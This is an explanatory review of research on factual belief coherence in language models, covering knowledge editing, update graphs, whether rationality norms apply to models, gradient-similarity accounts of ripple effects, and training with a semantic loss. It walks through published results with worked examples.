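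Hase and colleagues trained a language model on an artificial world so that the right answers would be known. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote them as simple sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". The facts used ten relations, arranged in five pairs so that one fact made another more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their likely occupation, and place of birth affected citizenship. The text stated about 100,000 true facts, with some deliberate noise. The 83-million-parameter model memorised more than 90% of the true facts.

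They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. For a basic fact, the model mostly counts the sentences that give each answer. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible answer and adds the real ones. If there are three possible schools, which appear 6, 4 and 0 times, their probabilities are 7/13, 5/13 and 1/13. An edit is treated as additional observations, the fewest that bring the new answer's probability to at least 95%. In this example, changing the person's school to the third one takes 227 additional observations, since 228/240 = 0.95.

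For a fact that depends on another, the Bayesian model averages over the possibilities:

$$p(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school}).$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of one school's graduates and 10% of another's are architects. If a person has an 80% chance of having graduated from the first school and a 20% chance of having graduated from the second, the chance that they are an architect is 50%. If an edit raises the chance of the second school to 95%, the chance that they are an architect falls to 12.5%.

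Hase and colleagues made 5,000 such test cases. They edited the language model's weights with a standard method and compared its answers with the Bayesian model's. The table shows how often the two agreed. The last two columns cover only the edits that should also change a dependent fact about the same person or thing.

| Fact tested | All edits, before | All edits, after | Dependent fact should change, before | Dependent fact should change, after |
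|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| A dependent fact, same subject | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| The same relation, another subject | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| The dependent relation, another subject | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The edits worked for the edited sentence and barely disturbed facts about other subjects. But when an edit should have changed a second fact, the model gave the right new answer 1% of the time. In the paper's example, the researchers changed where Grace Stone Coates studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that change. The drop from 97% to 1% therefore probably happened because the correct answer changed and the model kept the old one, not because the edit damaged the model's answers.

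The edited model also failed to connect the new fact with simple statements about it. Hase and colleagues compared the probability that the model gave the answer with the probability that it called the full sentence true. The average gap rose from 0.40 before the edits to 0.52 after. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after, so most of that incoherence came from the original training.

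Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, since this one memorised its text without learning basic logic. The Bayesian model also had an advantage, because the dependencies between relations were given to it, while the language model had to infer them from the text. A constraint solver, which they didn't test, would share this advantage. If its graph contained the link between school and occupation, it could at least detect that the second fact should change, as it did for the tower at w = 2.

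### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

Using a Bayesian model as the standard assumes that a language model ought to revise its beliefs rationally. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) examine that assumption in *Are Language Models Rational?* They distinguish irrational systems, which break the norms of rationality, from arational ones, such as toasters, to which those norms don't apply. The inconsistencies described in the earlier sections count as failures of rationality only if the norms apply to language models.

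Their case against applying the norms starts from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Training on text alone rewards a model for predicting the next word. An internal state that helps with this works as it should even if it misrepresents the world, so it isn't a belief. The text also contains contradictions, and a model that reproduces them has learned it well. People, however, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

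Hofweber and colleagues argue that the norms of coherence apply to models that developers train further to give truthful answers, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters judge to be true. Such training gives the model's internal states truth as a goal, and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. The norms would therefore apply to the chatbots that people use but not to the raw models they are built on. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be close enough to the truth.

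To extend the argument to degrees of belief, they need a definition of a model's credence in a statement p. They ask the model whether p is the case and compare the total probability of replies that agree, as(p), with that of replies that disagree, ds(p):

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

If 60% of the probability goes to "yes" and similar replies, 20% to "no" and similar replies, and the rest to evasions, the credence is 0.75. The definition doesn't require the credences in p and in its negation to add up to 1, so it can be used to detect incoherence. The definition fails for a model that lies, because it is based only on the model's answers.

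Hofweber and colleagues then use a 1998 result by the philosopher James Joyce. The Brier score adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. Joyce showed that for any credences that violate the laws of probability, others obey those laws and score better whatever happens. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that Taiwan would be blockaded and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. Taking 11.5 points off each gives 23.5% and 76.5%, which add up to 100%. The score then improves from 1.20 to 1.17 if the blockade happens, and from 0.137 to 0.110 if it doesn't. A system that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent. A coherent forecast can still score worse than an incoherent one, though. A forecast of 90% for and 10% against would score 1.62 if the blockade didn't happen.

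The strongest objections that Hase and colleagues collect concern who or what has the beliefs. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may act as a simulator that represents different authors in different contexts. The beliefs would then belong to the simulated authors, and two contradictory answers may come from two of them. Or the model may be more like a database, which has no goal of being consistent, so any contradiction would be the fault of the people who built it. Hase and colleagues reply that training for truthfulness makes models less like a simulator or a database, but that nobody knows by how much.

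It is also hard to test which view is right, because a model that gives inconsistent answers may be failing to be rational or may be reproducing inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to tell these apart by training models on text with a known amount of inconsistency, which is one purpose of the artificial world described above. They report that the model's probabilities seemed to follow the inconsistency in its training text, and they take this as evidence that the norms have some effect. The published results are less encouraging, since even before any edit the model's probabilities differed from the Bayesian ones by 0.23 to 0.24 on average.

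The two 2024 papers share four authors but set different standards for an edit. *Are Language Models Rational?* argues that Bayesian updating doesn't yet apply to language models, because it isn't clear what would count as evidence for one. An edit is made to the model from outside, and the norms apply only to the result, which should be coherent. Coherence would rule out placing a tower in both Rome and France, but it gives no reason to prefer making Trudeau American to making Obama Canadian. The other paper's Bayesian standard does give a reason, though it is better understood as a goal for designers of editing methods than as an obligation on the model.

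Work from 2026 focuses less on the philosophical question than on whether the concepts are useful. Dies and colleagues point out that nobody trains language models to keep one coherent system of probabilities, and they study departures from coherence rather than treating them as a reason to give up the framework. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested models on decision problems and concluded that, at least in such settings, "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do. It also found that the probabilities these models state measure their underlying beliefs relatively well.

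*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires, for example, that the chance of rain tomorrow equal the average of its chances with and without a storm front, weighted by how likely each case is. The most coherent model did about 4.5 times better than the least coherent one. Where incoherence persisted, it was specific to particular questions, was unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and was a sign that the model's answer was wrong. Developers therefore have a practical reason to look for incoherence, even if the model isn't subject to norms of rationality. If a language model is only a database, as one of the objections holds, its developers are responsible for making its answers agree, and they could use an external solver to do so.

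## Mapping which answers change when one belief is edited in the weights

A solver given a new fact changes other labels only where rules link them to that fact. Such rules don't limit an edit to a model's weights. The same weights help produce every answer, so an edit made for one statement can change answers about unrelated ones, and the surest way to find out which is to ask the model again. Hase and colleagues did this in 2021 for every statement in two test sets and drew the results as update graphs. *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023) is the peer-reviewed version of the study.

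### Building an update graph

The models were copies of RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) trained to label sentences true or false. One test set came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with claims such as "Tardigrades are also known as space bears". The other came from LeapOfThought, which pairs a true fact ("A viper is a vertebrate") with a claim whose label follows from it ("A viper has a brain").

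The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the model's label for every statement.
2. Choose a statement u and train the model on it, for up to 100 small steps, to reverse its label.
3. Ask about every other statement again, and draw an arrow from u to each statement whose label has changed.
4. Restore the original weights.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the next statement.

Each edit reverses the model's label, whether or not that label was correct. The FEVER models labelled about 78% of the test claims correctly, so most of the edits in that graph introduced an error.

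Comparing these measured arrows with the logical links of a constraint graph would reveal two kinds of fault. Suppose a model believes that a viper is a vertebrate and has a brain. If an edit makes it deny the brain, it should also deny that a viper is a vertebrate, so a missing arrow there means the edit failed to propagate. An arrow from the brain claim to "Chile is a country" would be an unwanted side effect. If an edit instead makes the model deny that a viper is a vertebrate, its belief about the brain doesn't have to change, because a viper that isn't a vertebrate could still have a brain.

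### What the graphs contain

A set of n statements can have up to n(n − 1) arrows, or about 109 million for FEVER and 75 million for LeapOfThought. The shares and averages in the table follow from the published counts.

| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Arrows | 1.88 million | 9.71 million |
| Share of possible arrows | 1.7% | 13% |
| Mean arrows out of a statement | 180 | 1,120 |
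| Arrows out, 95th percentile | 390 | 3,087 |
| Arrows in, 95th percentile | 1,088 | 5,347 |
| Right answers spoiled by one edit, 95th percentile | 211 | 2,752 |

On LeapOfThought, 5% of edits each changed more than 3,087 other labels (the 95th percentile), over a third of the set. The worst 5% of edits each turned at least 2,752 right answers into wrong ones, a figure that appears only in the 2021 version of the paper.

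On LeapOfThought, the number of correct answers that became wrong is about 89% of the number of changed labels at the same percentile. The models had labelled about 89% of those statements correctly before the edits, so this is roughly what we would expect if the edits flipped right and wrong labels at the same rate. On FEVER the ratio is 54%, well below the 78% of labels that were right beforehand, which suggests that wrong labels flipped more easily. The comparison is rough because the two counts may come from different edits.

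Incoming arrows are much more concentrated than outgoing ones. The most sensitive 5% of FEVER statements, about 520 of them, each received more than 1,088 arrows, six times the mean. Together they received at least 30% of all arrows in the graph. The most sensitive 5% of LeapOfThought statements changed after more than 60% of the edits.

Hase and colleagues also conclude that the model has "core" beliefs, because editing some beliefs changes hundreds of others. These counts describe the effects of the edits, but they don't show that other beliefs depend on the core ones. Reversing a label that the model assigns with high confidence may require a larger change to the weights, which would change more answers even if no other beliefs depended on that statement.

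Every statement in both graphs had at least one arrow. Hase and colleagues infer from this that editing the right belief can change any other belief, but this doesn't quite follow, since a statement with only outgoing arrows would also count as connected.

### Do the arrows follow any logic?

When Hase and colleagues looked through parts of the graphs, they found no clear reason why some beliefs were connected and others weren't. They describe the arrows as "essentially random" and call this a new negative result about how models organise beliefs. In one example, reversing the model's label for the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" is from the album *Nextlevelism* also reversed its label for the claim that Cinco Paul wrote *Despicable Me 2*.

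This is an impression from reading samples. Most samples would look random even if the model had some sensible links, because nearly all pairs of FEVER claims are about unrelated subjects. LeapOfThought has 4,321 fact-claim pairs, so its own entailments could account for at most 8,642 arrows, under 0.1% of the total.

The editing experiments in the same paper provide a more direct test. When the model wrongly rejected a LeapOfThought fact, it labelled the paired claim correctly 58.3% of the time. After an edit corrected the fact, using the same kind of optimiser as for the graphs, this rose to 72.5%. The edits changed only 4.5% of all other labels, so labels for the entailed claims changed much more often than the rest, and mostly in the right direction, though more than a quarter were still wrong.

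One of the two broad patterns Hase and colleagues found is that wrong beliefs were more sensitive than right ones. On FEVER, wrong labels changed after about 4% of the edits to other statements, and right labels after 2.5%. The average should lie between these two rates, but the published count of 1.88 million arrows implies that the average label changed after only 1.7% of edits. The direction of the difference agrees with the estimate from the spoiled answers, but the exact rates are unreliable.

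Statements about the same person or thing were also harder to hold fixed. A separate experiment tested this on Wikidata5m, a database of facts, using BART-base, a 139-million-parameter model that writes out answers. For example, changing which award the chemist Mary Good received should not change the model's answer about where she studied. After such edits, 63.5% of the answers to randomly chosen questions stayed the same, compared with 47.9% of the answers to questions about the edited person or thing. The model answered only about 10% of the Wikidata5m questions correctly before editing, so most of these answers were already wrong, and wrong answers are easier to disturb.

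### Update-transitivity

Hase and colleagues also measured whether the arrows form consistent chains. If editing A changes B, and editing B changes C, update-transitivity is the share of such cases in which editing A also changes C:

$$\text{update-transitivity} = \frac{\text{number of triples with } A \to B,\ B \to C \text{ and } A \to C}{\text{number of triples with } A \to B \text{ and } B \to C}.$$

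Suppose a model believes that Rex is an animal, a mammal and a dog. If an edit makes it deny that Rex is an animal, it should also deny that he is a mammal, and therefore that he is a dog. If it still calls Rex a dog after the edit, its beliefs are inconsistent.

The score was 66.6% on FEVER and 24.4% on LeapOfThought, where Hase and colleagues used only 4,000 statements to save computation. They consider both results negative because they think a logically consistent model should score 100% on these datasets.

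If each possible arrow existed independently with the same probability, update-transitivity would equal the share of possible arrows that exist, which is 1.7% on FEVER and 13% on LeapOfThought. Both measured scores are well above that, so the arrows aren't statistically random, even if they make no sense to a reader. But the high scores may not come from logical connections between the statements. A statement that flips after most edits will complete nearly every chain that ends in it, because editing the first statement in the chain is likely to flip it too. Incoming arrows are spread very unevenly across statements, which probably raises the scores this way, though Hase and colleagues didn't measure by how much.

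A model can also score high and have absurd beliefs. One that reversed all its labels after any edit would score 100%. The song and the film are part of a chain that passes this test, and the chain's middle link is a claim about when the singer Bessie Smith died.

According to Appendix D of the paper, even a sensible model could score below 100%, because a fourth belief may decide whether B affects C. Suppose Ann runs a shop on Mondays and Ben runs it on every other day. A model believes that today is Monday (A), Ann is at work (B), the shop is open (C) and Ben is at home (D). If an edit makes the model deny only that Ann is at work, it should conclude that the shop is closed, because nobody is running it. If an edit makes it deny that today is Monday, it should conclude that Ben is at work instead of Ann and the shop is still open. Editing A should therefore change B, and editing B should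 change C, but editing A should not change C.

Hase and colleagues therefore expect 100% only where there is no reason to suspect such a belief, as between Bessie Smith's death and the authorship of *Despicable Me 2*. There are millions of triples, too many to check by hand, so the share of broken chains that are actual errors is unknown.

### How consistent the models were before any edit

Some of the model's inconsistency existed before any edit. On LeapOfThought, Hase and colleagues found that when the model accepted a fact, it labelled the paired claim correctly 85.6% of the time. They also tested the contrapositive, that a model that mislabels the claim, for instance by denying that a viper has a brain, should also reject the fact that a viper is a vertebrate. The model did so only 16.5% of the time.

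The same mistakes produce both scores, even though the scores seem to describe different models. The table shows roughly what the published averages imply for 1,000 pairs.

| | Claim labelled correctly | Claim labelled wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact accepted | 802 | 135 | 937 |
| Fact rejected | 36 | 27 | 63 |

The same 135 pairs break both the rule and its contrapositive. They are 14% of the 937 pairs in which the model accepted the fact, but 83% of the 162 pairs in which it got the claim wrong. Every fact in this dataset is true, so a model that accepted all of them and got even one claim wrong would score 0% on the contrapositive. Hase and colleagues suspect that the model is too ready to answer "true". If its errors on facts and claims were independent, the contrapositive score would be about 6%, so the actual score of 16.5% shows a weak connection between them.

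Wrong answers changed more easily than right ones when a question was reworded, as they did after an edit. On zsRE, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia, BART-base gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5% of the time. The rate was 91.8% when the answer to the original question was right and 61.4% when it was wrong. On Wikidata5m, the overall rate was 25.8%.

### What the graph depends on

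An update graph shows which labels an edit flips, but not how much the underlying probabilities change. Suppose an edit lowers the probability that the model gives to "true" from 0.51 to 0.49 for one statement and from 0.99 to 0.55 for another. The graph has an arrow only to the first statement, although the second changed far more. Some statements may have so many incoming arrows because their probabilities are near 0.5, where almost any edit can flip the label. Hase and colleagues list the reliance on labels as a limitation and note that some of their data are noisy. For example, LeapOfThought contains sentences such as "A sunlight is a good health", about which the model probably has no firm belief.

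The arrows also depend on the editing method, since many different changes to the weights reverse the same label. Hase and colleagues made the edits for the graphs with standard training algorithms, AdamW for FEVER and SGD for LeapOfThought. Their main proposal is a different method, SLAG (Sequential, Local, and Generalizing), which trains a second network to produce the weight changes. Its training rewards changes that give the edited statement its new label and penalises changes to the model's output on unrelated statements. It can also reward correct answers to reworded and entailed statements, though the final versions for FEVER and LeapOfThought left those rewards out. SLAG builds on KnowledgeEditor, an earlier system of the same kind.

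The table shows how many other labels changed when each method corrected one wrong belief.

| Editing method | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| SLAG | 1.6% | 5.1% |

The standard algorithms disturbed other statements the least, but Hase and colleagues had tuned them carefully. When they removed SLAG's penalty for disturbing other statements, a single edit changed 60% of the other FEVER labels, compared with 1.7% with the penalty. An update graph built with that version would have had dozens of times more arrows from the same starting model, so the number of arrows depends on both the model and the editing method.

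It also matters whether an edit corrects a wrong answer or reverses a right one. On LeapOfThought, corrections changed 4.5% of the other labels, while the graph, most of whose edits reversed right answers, has 13% of its possible arrows. The two figures come from different runs, so the comparison is only indicative, but correcting mistakes probably does less damage than the graph suggests. However, the graph covers only single edits to the original model. After ten corrections in a row without restoring the weights, 8% of the other labels had changed on FEVER and 17% on LeapOfThought.

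Computing time also limits how large an update graph can be. Building the graph for FEVER took 25 hours on one graphics card, or just under nine seconds per edit, and the one for LeapOfThought took 17.5 hours. Ten times as many statements would need a hundred times as many tests, or about 100 days at the FEVER rate if testing takes most of the time. Update-transitivity takes even more computation because it involves triples of statements, and computing it for 4,000 statements took 45 hours. Any permanent edit also makes the graph out of date, since the graph describes the old weights.

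### Why unrelated answers change

A simple approximation accounts for some of this behaviour. Training a model to give answer x moves its weights along the gradient of log P(x), the direction that raises the answer's probability fastest. For a small step of size η, the effect on another answer y is

$$\Delta \log P(y) \approx \eta\; \nabla \log P(x) \cdot \nabla \log P(y).$$

Editing one answer makes the other more likely if their gradients point in similar directions, whatever the two answers are about. The dot product of the gradients is the same whether x or y is edited, but arrows often run only one way. Under this approximation, these one-way arrows would come from differences in how large a step each edit needs and how close each label is to flipping.

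In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of an edited fact and a related fact in GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They call this score GradSim, and its correlation with how well an edit carried over to facts that should change was as high as 0.85. Recent editing methods usually succeed on more than 90% of direct edits but on no more than about half of the related facts.

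In one of the paper's failure cases, an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria also led the models to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated sentences had very similar gradients, so the edit made "Syria" more likely for both. The abstract attributes the paper's failure cases to low gradient similarity, but this explanation fits a different case, in which an edit made in one language didn't carry over to another.

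GradSim doesn't yet explain most arrows in an update graph. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in probability on facts that an edit should have left alone, and most arrows in the FEVER graph connect facts of that kind. They also acknowledge that their study is purely correlational.

Other experiments suggest that the spread of an edit depends on the content of the new fact. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found that after a model learned one text that used the colour word "vermilion" in an outlandish way, it also used the word for human skin, polluted water and sand, replacing answers it had previously given with high certainty. The best predictor of this spread was the probability the model had given to the keyword before training. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024)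 found that a model trained on the false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago also gave "79" for their running speed and the distance they travelled. Mundane facts and randomly jumbled ones spread much less. Since the "vermilion" text replaced confident answers, changes to unrelated answers can't all be explained by those answers already being close to changing.

### Maps of larger models

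Nobody appears to have published an update graph for a model larger than RoBERTa-base, made by editing every statement in a large set and testing all the others. The closest equivalent, *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026), predicts the links between 11,427 facts instead of measuring them. It covers GPT2-XL, GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which are old by 2026 standards but 12 to 64 times the size of RoBERTa-base.

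The CLaRE method feeds each fact to the model once and stores the hidden state from a layer about a third of the way through. It links two facts if the cosine similarity of their states is above 0.7, the level at which side effects began to rise sharply in the tests. For Llama 3, each fact needs about 16 kilobytes of storage, compared with 32 gigabytes for its full gradient, so comparing all 65 million pairs takes few computing resources.

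To test the predictions, Baser and colleagues edited facts with five methods and measured how much the model's output shifted on 1,000 pairs of facts per model. The rank correlation between CLaRE's score and the size of the shift was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which tends to produce higher correlations than random sampling. For Llama 3, their main comparison gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88, but a second analysis, supposedly of the same pairs and layer, gives 0.62 to 0.71.

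The predicted maps have hubs, which are facts linked to many others, like the "core" beliefs described in 2021. In GPT-J, the fact with the most links was Kate Winslet's citizenship, which was linked to 1,257 others, or 11% of the corpus. Three of the next four were Audrey Hepburn's places of birth, death and burial. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 88% of the links joined facts about different subjects, so a developer who checked only facts about the edited person would miss most of the facts that the edit might change.

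CLaRE's links have no direction, because cosine similarity is the same both ways, and they predict the size of a shift but not whether the answer will change. High similarity doesn't guarantee a large shift. In GPT2-XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden have a similarity of 0.88, but editing Denmark's capital to London changed the probability of "Stockholm" by only about 7%. Baser and colleagues describe the side effects for other pairs as minimal, though they seem large. After an edit to Italy's official language, for example, the log-probability of the right answer for the Dutch Republic shifted by 2.12, a factor of about eight in probability.

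## Training the constraints into the model

An edit to the weights can change unrelated answers and fail to update related ones. A solver avoids both problems within its graph, but it corrects only the statements it is given and has to run again for every new batch of questions. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) point out in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* that a solver also can't guarantee that a statement gets the same label in two separate runs. They trained models on the rules instead, so that the answers would be consistent without a solver.

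A MaxSAT solver is hard to use inside training. Training makes small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers an error, but a solver's output jumps from one labelling to another and gives no such direction. The semantic loss, by contrast, is a smooth measure of how badly a model's answers fit a rule.

### The semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined this loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that a model's outputs satisfy a rule. Take the rule "A implies B", where A is "a sparrow is a bird" and B is "a sparrow has feet". Let p(A) and p(B) be the probabilities that the model answers yes to each, and treat the two answers as independent. The only way to break the rule is to accept A and reject B, so

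$$P = 1 - p(A)\,\big(1 - p(B)\big), \qquad L = -\ln P.$$

With p(A) = 0.9 and p(B) = 0.3, P is 0.37 and the loss is 0.99. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p(A)} = \frac{1 - p(B)}{P} = 1.89, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p(B)} = -\frac{p(A)}{P} = -2.43.$$

When a model is trained to satisfy the rule "if a sparrow is a bird, then it has feet," gradient descent adjusts the probabilities of both statements. It raises the probability that a sparrow has feet and lowers the probability that a sparrow is a bird, because the rule also holds when its premise is false.

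How far each belief moves depends on how confident the model already is about it. Training adjusts the log odds of each probability, with a downward pull on A proportional to 1 − p(A) and an upward pull on B proportional to p(B). In the example these are 0.1 and 0.3, so the log odds of B move three times as fast. If each belief could move separately, in very small steps, B would reach 0.90 by the time A had fallen to 0.82. A model that starts at 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B would move in the wrong direction, with A falling to 0.20 while B rose only to 0.14.

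In an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) warn that the loss alone "can hinder factuality". They add the known fact to the rule, which becomes "A is true, and A implies B". Then P is p(A) × p(B) = 0.27, the loss is 1.31, and the gradients are −1.11 for p(A) and −3.33 for p(B), so training raises both beliefs. If A is known to be false, the loss lowers p(A) and leaves p(B) alone.

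The loss −ln(p(A) × p(B)) is the sum of −ln p(A) and −ln p(B), which is the usual training loss (cross-entropy) for two statements labelled true. Once people have labelled the premise, the rule only supplies a label for the conclusion.

Xu and colleagues proved that their formula is the only one, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements, such as that a stricter rule must never have a lower loss. Logically equivalent rules therefore have the same loss, so stating an exclusion in both directions within one formula adds nothing, whereas doing so in BeliefBank doubled its weight. They tested the loss on images of handwritten digits, with the rule that exactly one of the ten digits is the right label. With 100 labelled images, adding the rule raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. The method still needed those labels because the rule doesn't determine which digit an image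 shows.

Rules with many statements need a faster calculation, because the number of true/false combinations doubles with each statement. Calanzone and colleagues use software that rewrites each rule as a compact sum. For example, if being a bird (1) and breathing (2) each imply being an animal (3), five of the eight combinations satisfy both implications, and their total probability simplifies to p₃ + (1 − p₃)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Rewriting a BeliefBank rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

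### Rules as a source of labels

Calanzone and colleagues call the resulting models LoCo-LMs, short for logically consistent language models. They began with Macaw-large, the model used with ConCoRD, and trained it on BeliefBank's 1,072 calibration facts about seven entities, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer. They then tested it on 12,636 statements about 85 other entities, with the same general rules as in training.

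The table shows the results on the test statements. The set of 796 facts excludes those that appear only as conclusions of rules, and the other samples are random.

| Method | Labelled facts | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 0 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | 0 (settings tuned only) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cross-entropy | 796, no pure conclusions | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | 796, no pure conclusions | 0.96 | 0.99 |
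| Cross-entropy | about 54 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Semantic loss | about 54 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Cross-entropy | about 107 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Semantic loss | about 107 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Cross-entropy | about 804 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss | about 804 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The best LoCo-LM beat ConCoRD on both measures, but it had learned from labelled facts and from the rules used to score it, neither of which ConCoRD's solver had. The F1 of 0.03 came from training on facts that were about 90% false, after which the model called almost everything false.

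When cross-entropy training also included some conclusions, it reached an F1 of 0.97 with about 800 facts, within a point or two of the semantic loss. The rules therefore helped mainly by replacing labels. Their benefit was clearest with about 54 labelled facts. By 107, the two methods had nearly equal F1, although the semantic loss kept a small lead in consistency. The semantic loss is useful where labels are scarce and someone has already written good rules.

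### Side effects and unseen cases

Calanzone and colleagues also trained three versions of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They trained one with the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, one with implications whose premises are known, and one with both. The scores below are averages over four wordings of the answer options. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

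| Model | F1 | Consistency on implications | Consistency on negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 44.9 |
| 7B, cross-entropy | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 116.9 |
| 7B, negation rule | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| 7B, implications | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
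| 7B, combined rules | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

The version trained on implications was almost always right about BeliefBank's statements, but it gave a statement and its negation the same label 99% of the time. It had apparently learned to ignore the word "not". Calanzone and colleagues say this is expected because the training didn't include negations. Adding the negation rule to the training largely fixed this, but F1 fell to 0.75.

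The averages combine scores that depend on the wording of the answer options. When the options were "true" and "false" or "yes" and "no", the version trained on the negation rule scored 0.92 and 1.00 on negation. With "correct" and "incorrect" or "right" and "wrong", it scored 0.01 and 0.00. The training seems to have used only the first two pairs, so the model had learned the rule only for particular prompts. The combined version was much more stable, scoring 0.76 to 0.91.

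The paper reports that perplexity rose by 19% to 28% after training, although it also states that training didn't harm fluency. The rise was still far smaller than the 123% after cross-entropy training. For Llama 3.1 8B, where the combined rules raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.73, the reported perplexity is 78.22 both before and after training. An exact match is unlikely if the weights changed, so the second figure probably comes from the original model.

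To test whether knowledge carries over from a category to its members, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on six entities such as "dog" and "car", with 1,227 rules, and tested it on 432 subtypes. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and consistency on implications from 0.63 to 0.80. But consistency on reversed implications ("if it is not an animal, it is not a dog") fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

The test on unseen rules is much weaker evidence. Without further training, the BeliefBank models answered questions about 302 reasoning trees from EntailmentBank, and the version trained on implications satisfied 98% of the rules at every depth. Every statement in those trees is true, so a model that always answers yes would score 100%. In the yes/no format, this version answered yes 2,557 times, never answered no, and gave 78 invalid replies. It may have known the facts or just had a habit of saying yes,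 and the test can't separate the two. In the true/false format, the combined version called 1,756 of the 2,635 true statements false.

### How much a rule can teach

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, use the semantic loss to evaluate models and leave training to future work. They also calculate how much information a rule carries. "A implies B" excludes one of the four combinations of truth values, so choosing the values by coin flips would satisfy it 75% of the time, and knowing that it holds gives −log₂ 0.75 = 0.415 bits. "Exactly one of A and B is true" carries 1 bit, and "A and B are both true" carries 2.

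Their formula for the gradient of the loss separates this quantity from the model's current fit:

$$\nabla L = -\,\frac{P_0}{P}\; 2^{I}\; \nabla P,$$

where P₀ is the probability of satisfying the rule by chance and I is its information in bits. For the sparrow the two factors are 2.03 and 1.33, and with the known fact added they are 0.93 and 4. Since 2^I equals 1/P₀, the product is always 1/P, so a more informative rule doesn't by itself guarantee a larger update. The formula does suggest why implications alone are a poor substitute for ordinary training, which scores every word of a text and so uses the most informative kind of rule. Richardson and colleagues propose that logical rules may be more useful for choosing which examples to train on.

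They also tested next-word predictions after phrases such as "A golden retriever is a" in 12 models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. If a model supports "dog", it should also support "mammal". The smallest Gemma 3 model satisfied such implications better than chance in 79.7% of cases and the largest in 45.2%, with similar declines in Llama 3 and Qwen3. In all three families, larger models gave less probability to the general word. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, they also tended to give more to the specific word.

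Richardson and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean larger models reason worse. "Dog" is the more natural word there, and a model can give it a higher probability while still believing that a golden retriever is a mammal. Training on the rule with these probabilities could therefore change a belief that was already correct. LoCo-LMs avoid this problem by prompting the model to judge whether each statement is true, but this makes them sensitive to answer format, as described above.

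### Unlearning the beliefs behind a wrong answer

LoCo-LMs need people to supply the rules. REFLEX gets its rules from the model, but its repairs don't change the model's weights. Calanzone and colleagues suggest eliciting a model's beliefs as REFLEX does and then applying the semantic loss, but they haven't tried this. The weakness of this approach is that a model that believes spiders are rodents would be training on its own mistake.

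Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, use the correct answers to decide which beliefs to remove. They don't use a constraint graph or a solver. Their method has three steps:

1. Find a question that the model answers wrongly.
2. Have the model fill in the reason in "The concise fact to solve the problem is that ... Therefore, the answer is ...", once with its wrong answer in place and once with the correct one.
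3. Change the weights to make the wrong answer and its reason less likely, and the correct answer and its reason more likely. The second goal has half the weight of the first.

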